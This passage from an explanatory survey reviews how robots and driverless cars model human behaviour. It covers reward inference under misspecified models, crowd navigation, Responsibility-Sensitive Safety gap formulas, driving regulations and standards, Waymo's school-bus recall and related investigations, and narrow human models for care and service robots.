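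The next test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot inferred the pad's position from 10,000 observed actions, and the researchers repeated this with ten sets of observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others were still learning the game. Again, when D was small, the error in the robot's estimate of the pad's position was also small.

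Finally, ten people played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined play and treated it as the true human. They then gradually changed the robot's model from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the better the robot located the pad. There was no sign of a small error in the model causing a huge error in the inference.

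This is encouraging, but the case is a favourable one because each new version of the model contains more of the right answer. Designers usually improve a model by adding an assumption about people, which can correct one error but introduce another.

A robot may not need an exact model of a person's biases. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and found that a robot that assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, often did much better than one that assumed the person was noisily rational. The robot could even learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In their driving simulation, a driver had one of four possible preferences, so the robot could gain at most 1.39 units of information. It gained 0.70 units from watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, but only 0.004 from one who planned seven steps ahead, because the far-sighted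 driver did much the same thing whatever she preferred.

### Options the person did not have

A robot with a correct model of how people choose can still misjudge what they want if it is mistaken about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts and an expensive, flashy one with fewer. She notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

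They compared different versions of this mistake on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best path available to her, and the robot inferred her preferences as if she had chosen from a different list of paths. Regret is the reward lost because the robot had the wrong list. A negative figure means the mistake happened to help. Each row averages 24 cases.

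| The robot's list of paths | Was the best path on either list open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some she did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some she did not have | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The last kind of mistake caused far more regret than the others, reaching 24.7 in the worst case. Suppose a person has only two paths, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot's list of her options includes that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path she rejected. Her choice is the worst on the list, so the robot infers that she wants a long walk through lava, when she actually prefers short paths that avoid it.

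If the robot's list had included the path she rejected, the robot would have had some evidence that she dislikes lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a long list. If a person does something that isn't on the list, the robot at least has proof that its model is wrong and can fall back on a safe default.

The lists in the table were random, so the averages don't show how often a real robot would make each mistake. A workplace robot could make such a mistake with a technician who walks past a dangerous machine every day because the other corridor is locked. If the robot has no record of the lock, it may infer that she doesn't mind the danger and stop warning her.

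### Literal and teaching humans

People who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently to help it learn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she just pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she also tries to show the robot what the goal is. Suppose a robot is learning whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person is as likely to take the grass as the pavement, while a pedagogic person deliberately crosses the grass. When someone takes the pavement, a robot that assumes she is pedagogic concludes firmly that the grass is forbidden, while one that assumes she is literal concludes this only weakly.

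Both robots can be wrong about the person, and Milli and Dragan proved that one mistake is never worse than the other. Let U(person, robot) be how well the two do together:

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching)

A robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a person who teaches, so that person does at least as well with it as with a literal robot, which takes people as literal. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. Treating a teacher as literal is therefore at least as safe as treating a literal person as a teacher, whatever the task.

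They checked this against an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through coloured grids. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, which gave eight possible sets of rules, and reaching the goal earned ten points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would watch them. The robot had to work out from their moves which colours were safe.

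The literal robot was more accurate with both groups. Its lead with the teachers was not statistically significant, but theory predicts that the teaching robot should have won there. When Milli and Dragan replaced the teachers with simulated ones that followed the teaching model exactly, the teaching robot did win. So it did worse than predicted with the real teachers because they did not follow the model exactly.

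Differences between people explained part of the gap. The teaching model was a better description than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture of people, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the teaching robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody identified. The robot using the simpler, literal model was less affected by those departures too.

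A model that predicted people more accurately did not help the teaching robot. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small example, which works equally well in the factory hall. Suppose the robot has records of nine steps. Three were taken by people going to the canteen, who stepped right twice and straight ahead once. The other six were taken by people going to the left door, who stepped straight ahead twice and left four times. Two models agree about people going to the canteen but differ about people going to the left door.

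| | Left-door walkers step straight | Left-door walkers step left | Probability of the left door after a straight step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model 1 matches the records exactly and gives the nine steps four times the probability that Model 2 does. But the robot also has to infer destinations, and Model 2 is better for that. If the robot starts by treating the two destinations as equally likely, Model 1 gives the nine true destinations a combined probability of 12.5%, and Model 2 gives them 14.8%.

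Model 2 does better because its error happens to offset another one. The robot started from equal chances, but six of the nine steps were by people going to the left door. If the robot starts from the true proportion of two thirds, Model 1 reaches 14.8% and Model 2 only 12.8%. Correcting the human model can therefore make the robot's choices worse if a compensating error remains elsewhere.

### The freezing robot

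When a robot uses its model only for prediction, too much uncertainty can stop it from doing its job. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this happens in crowds. The robot forecasts each person's path separately, and each forecast spreads out over time. In a dense crowd, the forecasts cover every route, so the planner rates every route unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

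Several groups had tried to fix this with more accurate forecasts, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts of each person would not be enough. If a row of people were walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, exact forecasts of their paths would show no gap. In reality the people would move apart to let the robot through, but a model that predicts each person separately leaves that out.

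His alternative predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. It takes the separate forecasts and lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close at the same moment. The combinations that remain likely are mostly those in which people and robot make room for each other, and the robot follows its own path from the most probable one.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared these approaches in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, using 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot about as wide as a human torso had to cross six metres of floor. They counted a run as unsafe if they had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was getting out of the way.

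| How the robot predicted people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with several possible destinations each | 126 | 63% |
| Together, with one destination each | 89 | 28% |
| Together, with several possible destinations each | 108 | 19% |

Adding cooperation to the model helped much more than adding destinations. Without cooperation in its model, the robot often crept along the walls looking for a free path, and it could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. A fourth version, which drove straight ahead and slowed down for anyone in its way, was always safe but made no progress above about 0.5 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the predictive versions usually failed.

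An operator walked within a few metres of the robot throughout, and signs on the doors warned people about it, so people may have been more accommodating than usual. The result also depends on people being willing and able to make room for the robot.

Later work has tried to avoid freezing without relying on this. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are about to leave the robot no way out, and steers it around that area in advance. This cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. The method suits a robot that can take another route, but a robot whose task is in the middle of the crowd still has to go in.

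Stopping is not always a safe default for an ethical layer. Freezing only makes a delivery robot late, but a robot that is supposed to keep someone away from a hole will let that person fall if it freezes because it can't rule out bumping into a bystander.

### Tracking how well the model is doing

A robot can be more cautious when its model of the human is failing, rather than equally cautious all the time. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* by tracking β, which sets how reliably people choose the better option in the noisily rational model. They read a low β as a sign that the model is failing, not that the person is irrational.

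The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every movement. Three values are enough to show the effect in the example of the woman in the factory hall. Suppose the robot has assumed that she is going to the left door. She takes three steps towards it and then two towards the canteen. The probabilities of each kind of step stay the same throughout.

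| | β = 1 (model fits poorly) | β = 4 | β = 10 (model fits well) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After three steps to the left door | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| After two steps to the canteen | 55% | 39% | 6% |

Two unexpected steps outweigh three expected ones, so the robot leaves the person more room. The real system also gives older movements less weight, so it recovers faster when she becomes predictable again.

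Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated small four-rotor drone. The drone planned at a quarter of a metre a second, while people walked at about one metre a second, so it had to make room early. It rejected any path with a predicted collision risk above 1%. The researchers compared three versions, one that updated β and two that fixed it at 0.05 or 10.

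When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the version that updated β generally kept further from them than the other two and finished sooner. In the third test, people visited two known goals and then walked to one not on the list. All three versions kept similar distances, but the updating version finished several seconds sooner.

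To save time, the planner applies the 1% limit only to the riskiest moment of a path instead of adding up the risk over the whole path, so a path that meets the limit can have a total risk above 1%. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to compensate. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* speeds up this kind of inference by running it on faster hardware.

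The method also assumes that people do not react to the robot. That is reasonable for a small drone that should keep out of everyone's way, but Trautman blames this assumption for robots freezing. In a crowd, a robot that loses confidence in its model and widens its safety margins may soon have no safe path left.

β also cannot reveal every kind of mistake. If the woman believes that the left-hand room still has a floor, she walks straight to the door, as the motion model predicts. The robot's confidence rises with every step, although it may be wrong about what she knows. If its confidence falls, keeping away from her is the right response only when the robot itself is the danger.

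### Human likeness and usefulness

Designers usually judge a human model by how closely its behaviour resembles that of real people. In October 2026, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues at Monash University tested whether the most realistic models also produce the best robots. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, they used simulated people as training partners for robots that learn by trial and error.

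They built eight models of motorway drivers. Three combined traditional rules for following the car in front with a rule for changing lanes, three were neural networks trained on recordings of German motorways, and two accelerated and steered at random. For the second task, in which a person hands an object to a robot, they built six models of the giver's hand. Two followed simple geometric curves, one reproduced variations on recorded movements, and three were neural networks that responded to the robot's hand. These came from 1,281 recorded movements between pairs of people.

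The researchers trained a robot against each model three times. They tested every robot against every kind of model in its task, using new versions fitted to recordings they had held back. Each pairing ran for 100 episodes of driving or 200 handovers. A robot's overall score was its average reward across all the test models.

Separately, they rated each model with standard measures of human likeness. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of simulated and real movements. Density measures how closely real examples surround the simulated ones, and coverage measures how much of the real variety the model reproduces. Two more compare the amount of variety. The last compares features such as speed and acceleration one by one, using the same kind of divergence as Hong and colleagues.

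Each measure then picked the model it rated most human, and the researchers calculated the regret of that choice:

regret = (best robot's score − chosen robot's score) / (best robot's score − worst robot's score)

A regret of 0 means the measure picked the model that trained the best robot, and 1 means it picked the one that trained the worst. The first five measures need a compact summary of each movement, so the researchers tried many ways of making one. The table gives the worst result for each measure.

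| Measure of human likeness | Worst regret in driving | Worst regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Coverage | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Variety (average distance between movements) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Variety (similarity to the nearest real movement) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Divergence averaged over features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No measure was reliable in both tasks. Selecting by Fréchet distance gave the worst training partner for handovers under all 14 ways of summarising the movements. Density did well for handovers, but in driving the partner it led to depended on the summary used. Selecting by averaged divergence gave the best partner in one task and the worst in the other.

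In driving, the model closest to human drivers was a simple neural network with a crash rate of 63%. Closeness was averaged over speed, acceleration, and the distance and relative speed to the car in front, none of which measures collisions. Even the random drivers scored better on this measure than the three rule-based models, which almost never crashed. In handovers, the model that reproduced recorded movements had the lowest divergence and looked among the most human to the researchers, but the robot trained with it performed worst.

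Training a robot on the model it would later face was often not the best preparation. Against one of the rule-based driving models, the robot trained on that model earned an average reward of 26.9, and robots trained on five of the other seven models earned more. In general, robots trained on the crash-prone neural networks coped well with the orderly rule-based drivers, but robots trained on the orderly drivers struggled with the neural networks.

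Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners teach a robot to handle trouble, as long as the partners' behaviour has some structure. Robots trained with drivers who acted at random, and who crashed even more often, did poorly. The pattern was weaker in handovers, where the two sides have to cooperate.

The study tested robots only in simulation, so it shows which did best against other models, not against people. The scores are average rewards, which can hide rare but serious harm. The study also used its human models to train robots, whereas an ethical layer uses its model to predict what a particular person will do while the robot is running. A driver model that crashes all the time may be a useful opponent in training, but an ethical layer that relied on it would predict collisions everywhere and keep interfering.

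The same kind of test would still suit an ethical layer. Designers could run one layer with several human models on recorded encounters and compare the actions it chooses. They would learn more from this than from a likeness score about whether a model is right where the robot's decision depends on it. However, recordings can't show how the person would have reacted if the robot had stepped in.

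## Driverless cars

Vanderelst and Winfield list driverless cars first among the robots for which a limited human model should be feasible. Traffic suits such a model well because a driver can do little more than steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and all drivers have to learn much the same rules. Companies have also recorded an enormous number of encounters. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cars running the software of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week.

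These advantages are greatest on a motorway and much smaller outside a school. The car has the same steering and brakes in both places, so its degrees of freedom can't explain why it needs a better human model outside the school.

### Following and merging

Markkula and Dogar ask readers to imagine driving in traffic where software models of drivers control all the other cars. How simple could the models be before it made a difference? If every car is just following the one in front, they could be very simple. A model that keeps its speed, acceleration and braking within the usual human ranges might pass for a person without reproducing how drivers divide their attention or reach decisions.

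A driverless car's model of human drivers would need to include rare extremes. Real drivers sometimes react late or brake far too hard, and a car that assumes the driver ahead will never do either will follow too closely. Markkula and Dogar think probability distributions wide enough to include such behaviour could suffice.

Merging needs a much more detailed model. The modelled drivers must keep the same goal from one moment to the next, show what they are about to do through their indicators or lane position, notice the same signs from others, and make room as far as local rules and customs lead people to expect. Modelling this may require theory of mind and some measure of how much drivers care about each other's progress. In 2022, Markkula and Dogar described how to do this as an open question and offered their list only as a hypothesis about what matters. The list doesn't yet include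 the mistakes people make while merging.

Forecasting each driver separately fails in a dense queue, as it did for the robots that froze in crowds, because a gap opens only when another driver decides to let the car in.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One published safety rule for following another car models the driver ahead with little more than a single number. The rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a driving-technology company. RSS is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape another that swerves into it. RSS therefore requires that the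 car never cause an accident and that it allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. The first becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

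The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at b_min. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance. The last term is the distance the front car travels while braking at b_max, its assumed maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the safe gap is 0.

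Only b_max describes the driver ahead, apart from an assumption that she won't reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and that the rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s².

| Hardest braking assumed of the driver ahead | Safe gap | Time to cover it at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 28 m | 1.1 s |
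| 9 m/s² | 46 m | 1.8 s |
| No limit | 80 m | 3.2 s |

The assumption about how hard the driver ahead might brake adds 18 metres to the gap the car must keep. With no limit on that braking, the car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally like that. If the assumed limit is too low, the proof that the car will never hit anyone from behind no longer holds. Better brakes can make up for a worse human model. A car that keeps 28 metres behind a driver who then brakes at 9 m/s² may run into her if it can brake at only 5 m/s², but if it can brake at 8 m/s², it stops about 8 metres short of her even in the worst case.

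The calculation also takes little computing power. The car works out the limit on its own acceleration for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest, so it never has to consider combinations of what several drivers might do. Much like an ethical layer, the limit restricts whatever the planner proposes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to verify that the rule for following another car prevents collisions, and derived program code from the verified model. Like the proofs about the Bristol layer, this proof depends on its assumptions about people.

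The choice of b_max is also partly a moral judgement. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and notes that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. If the agreed figure is 6 m/s² and the driver ahead brakes at 9, the car behind may do everything RSS requires and still crash. It isn't responsible for the crash, but people in both cars are still hurt. An ethical layer that counts injuries therefore needs a figure that drivers hardly ever exceed, while one that only has to avoid blame can use a lower figure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values.

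They preferred a formal model because they did not believe that mileage could establish safety. They estimated that a human driver has about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident in each hour of driving. A car would need more than a million hours on the road, or some 30 million miles, to show that it was as safe as a human driver. It would need 30 billion miles to show that it was a thousand times safer, which they thought society would demand. At two million miles a week, that would take nearly 290 years, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

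Simulation doesn't avoid this problem, because a simulator also needs models of humans. Its simulated drivers may behave just like real ones around the current software but fail to react when a new version occasionally does something odd that would confuse real people.

### Stating the assumptions

A rule about following distance can contain an assumption about people without mentioning them. The original text of UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, bases the minimum gap on the car's own speed. In the version reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, the gap at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. With the values used in the table, RSS would require 17 metres at that speed if the driver ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s², and 24 metres if she brakes at up to 9 m/s². The regulation's gap is therefore enough for braking of up to about 10.6 m/s², a limit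 the rule does not state.

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, makes developers openly consider their assumptions about other road users. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum they must assume about those users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour when they build a safety model. People acquire these assumptions through daily driving, as IEEE explains in a white paper, and automated cars need a source for them too.

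IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a driver who approaches a pedestrian and must decide whether to allow for the pedestrian jumping sideways into the road without warning or to rely on her experience of what pedestrians do. This choice greatly affects how a car can drive. At 30 miles an hour, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² takes 2.4 seconds to stop, during which someone walking at an ordinary pace covers 3.4 metres. If developers assume that anybody may set off towards the car at any moment, the car has to slow down for everyone ahead who is within 3.4 metres of its path, which on many streets means everyone on the nearer pavement.

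Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to other road users' behaviour. Developers define a scenario, identify the movements that describe it, decide which of these matter for safety, and assume a bound for each. When one car follows another, the movement that matters is the leading driver's braking, and its bound is b_max.

A companion guide, IEEE (2024), covers how to choose values that fit the context, update them as a scene develops, and check them by analysing what the safety model then does. The working group also amended the original standard in IEEE 2846a of 2025. According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, following the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. But a stated bound at least lets investigators compare what the person did before a crash with what the developers had assumed she might do.

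### Selfish and cooperative drivers

Bounds on movement help less in a merge, where the outcome depends on what the other driver wants. In the late 2010s, researchers in two lines of work tried to model this directly.

Schwarting and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), had the car estimate a driver's social value orientation. This is a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome compared with her own. It can be written as an angle φ:

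value of an action = cos φ × her own gain + sin φ × the other driver's gain

At φ = 0° she cares only about herself, and at φ = 45° she gives herself and the other driver equal weight. Suppose that letting a car in delays her by one second and saves the other driver three. The value to her is 3 sin φ − cos φ, which is positive if φ is above about 18°. A car that detects her slowing down can infer that she is at least that considerate and predict that she will leave room.

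A driverless car merging from a slip road can infer how considerate another driver is from her speed only if she knew she had a choice. If she holds her speed because she hasn't noticed the car, she looks selfish, and if she slows down to read a road sign, she looks generous. Robots make the same kind of mistake when they infer a preference from the choice of a shopper who saw only one packet of peanuts, but the car may act on its mistake within a second or two.

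Sadigh and colleagues, in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), modelled the other driver as responding to the car, so that the car could choose actions for their effect on her. The car might move towards her lane because it predicts that she will slow down. It can also act to learn something about her, such as whether she is paying attention. A car that plans this way can merge from a slip road where a more cautious one would wait indefinitely. But if she doesn't respond as predicted, the car has created a danger.

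Markkula and Dogar expected models learned from data to become central to automated driving. Current systems still predict what other road users intend, using software that companies revise with each release. A December 2025 recall showed unusually clearly how such a prediction can lead a car to do the wrong thing.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and to wait until the flashing ends. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too soon. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

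Waymo's software had a feature that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and should move. The feature already existed, but it began to have this effect only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it while its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of twelve traffic citations and no collisions.

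This was a failure of accommodation, one of the abilities that Markkula and Dogar think merging requires. The car tried to make way for a school bus when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It described the remedy mainly as a change of priorities, so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer outranks staying put for a school bus. In an ethical layer, that would mean correcting for a bad prediction by changing the evaluation module. This is sensible, because a car with a strict enough rule about school buses doesn't need the prediction.

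The violations continued, however, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, and the regulator has not yet determined why. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

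At least one of the later incidents began with a different kind of mistake, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

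A car that obeys the school-bus law doesn't need to predict what the children will do, because the law requires it to stop in case they run into the road. Much of traffic law works this way, which is a large part of why a simple model of people can be enough for driving. The car still has to recognise when the law applies, and it can't count on other drivers to obey it.

Another possible remedy was to limit when the cars operate. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply with a written request to stop operating when students are usually picked up and dropped off. A car that is off the road at those times doesn't need a model of children boarding a bus, but its passengers have to travel some other way.

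### The human driver as a yardstick

Regulators and companies also use models of human drivers to judge how well a car drives. These models represent how a good driver would behave, so they have to leave out people who illegally pass school buses, even though a car needs to include those people in the model it uses to predict traffic in Austin.

UNECE, the UN commission responsible for Regulation 157, sets out two models of a "competent and careful" human driver in an annex to the regulation. The regulation applies only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, so the modelled driver faces only three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the modelled driver can avoid a collision in simulation, the automated car is expected to avoid it too.

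In the simpler model, the driver reacts in fixed steps. A car in the next lane can wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane before the driver notices. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and, if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding, another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the driver travels about 19 metres between the first sign of danger and the start of braking.

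The other model represents a driver who anticipates. It compares the gap with two distances, calculated much as in RSS, one for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and one for hard braking at 6 m/s². As the gap shrinks from the longer distance to the shorter one, the modelled driver brakes harder. The model assumes that the other car can brake at no more than 7 m/s².

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models against real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in front of the driver, using data from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. In each reconstruction, they removed the driver's emergency response, kept the car at a constant speed, and let one of the models control the braking.

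The simpler model generally braked later than the people had, and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The anticipating model generally braked much earlier than the people had, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the simpler model was less competent and careful than it was meant to be, that the anticipating model was overly careful, and that both needed substantial improvement before regulators relied on them.

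The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler model, because every driver in the sample had avoided a crash, and the selection left out drivers who were distracted or who escaped by steering. Still, a careful driver should be able to avoid the crashes these volunteers avoided. The error also matters in practice, because a benchmark model that brakes late classifies avoidable crashes as unavoidable, and an automated car can then pass the test without preventing them.

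The standard now covers far more than motorways. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, requiring a car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The draft rules used the same phrase as Regulation 157, "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that cars may not rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. This presumably rules out a model of humans that retrains itself in traffic, but not fixed software that estimates how considerate a particular driver is.

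A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 raised the question of what such a driver would do on an ordinary street. At about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, passed in front of that car and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour. The speed limit there was 25, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl reported minor injuries.

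Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Going by those speeds, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver.

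That comparison begins when the child appears. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into a similar question, whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at that hour, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Both federal investigations were still open when the safety board published its preliminary facts in March.

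A car's speed before a hazard appears can matter as much as the driver's reaction time, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The distance a car needs to slow from 17 miles an hour to 6 is enough to stop it completely from 15. This doesn't settle what would have happened in Santa Monica, because a slower car would also have arrived later, when the girl would have been somewhere else in the road. But a benchmark driver who only reacts lacks much of what makes a driver careful. To slow down in time, a driver has to predict people she can't see yet, such as children about to get out of a queue of cars outside a school.

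## Care and household assistants

A care robot may deal with the same woman every day for months, whereas a driverless car meets most people once, for a few seconds, and the harm it can do them is mainly physical. The robot could drop her on the way to her wheelchair, but it could also override her decisions, mislead her, embarrass her in front of visitors or fail to notice that she has stopped eating. Her position and speed reveal little about most of these harms, so the ethical layer needs a model of what she understands, wants and feels to predict them.

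The robot also has fewer rules to guide it. Traffic law specifies when drivers must stop for a school bus, but no comparable law specifies how many times a robot should remind someone to take a tablet before giving up.

### Three narrow models

Vanderelst and Winfield supported their claim about limited human models partly with three assistants that already had one.

A robot in a shopping centre has to judge when to walk up to a visitor. In *May I help you?*, Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015) first studied how human staff do this. Staff took a few steps towards a visitor who was coming over to talk, and showed that they were available if they weren't sure what the visitor wanted. Kato and colleagues then programmed a robot to estimate each visitor's intention and respond in the same way.

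*Dataset*, published by the Japanese research institute ATR, contains recordings of movement that can be used to estimate whether someone wants to talk to a robot. It has 63 paths of people who wanted to talk to a robot in an Osaka shopping centre and 67 of people who didn't. Each lasts ten seconds and gives the person's position, speed, direction of movement and the way they were facing. In a test in a shopping centre, Kato and colleagues found that their robot intruded less on passers-by and succeeded in starting conversations.

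In the recordings, people are labelled as not seeking interaction if they talked to the robot only after it approached them. This makes sense in a shop, where the main risk is bothering customers. In a care home, a resident who wants company might look just like one who wants to be left alone. An ethical layer there would have to weigh the risk of intruding against the risk of neglect, and the model covers only the first.

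Nigam and Riek (2015), in *Social Context Perception for Mobile Robots*, trained a classifier to recognise when an interruption is acceptable. Their human-height robot approached people in a university library and student centre and asked whether it could interrupt them. An operator steered it and chose whom to ask. The classifier received sound and video from the ten seconds before each approach and labelled each second "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

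They trained it on 60 encounters and tested it on another 109. The best version, which used only the volume and frequency of the sound, was right 70.64% of the time. But 770 of the 1,090 test samples came from encounters where the interruption was unwelcome, so always answering "unwelcome" would have scored the same. Another version scored 98% on held-out samples from the first set of encounters but 52% on the second set. Video was somewhat better at recognising whether the robot was in a study area, a dining area or a lobby. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "lobby".

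Vanderelst and Winfield cited this as a success, but it is weak evidence that a robot can tell when to approach someone. Even a perfect version would leave out the reason for the interruption, which matters because a student who doesn't want to chat with a robot would still want to be told that the building is on fire.

RIBA, a robot that lifts patients between a bed and a wheelchair, has the most physical of the three models. It has human-like arms with touch sensors and a soft foam exterior, according to RIKEN (2009), the Japanese institute where it was developed. Vanderelst and Winfield cite a 2012 version of RIBA's comfort estimate. In a follow-up paper, *Measurement of human body stiffness for lifting-up motion generation*, Ding, Ikeura and colleagues (2013) measured how soft different parts of the body are so that the robot could lift a person with less pain.

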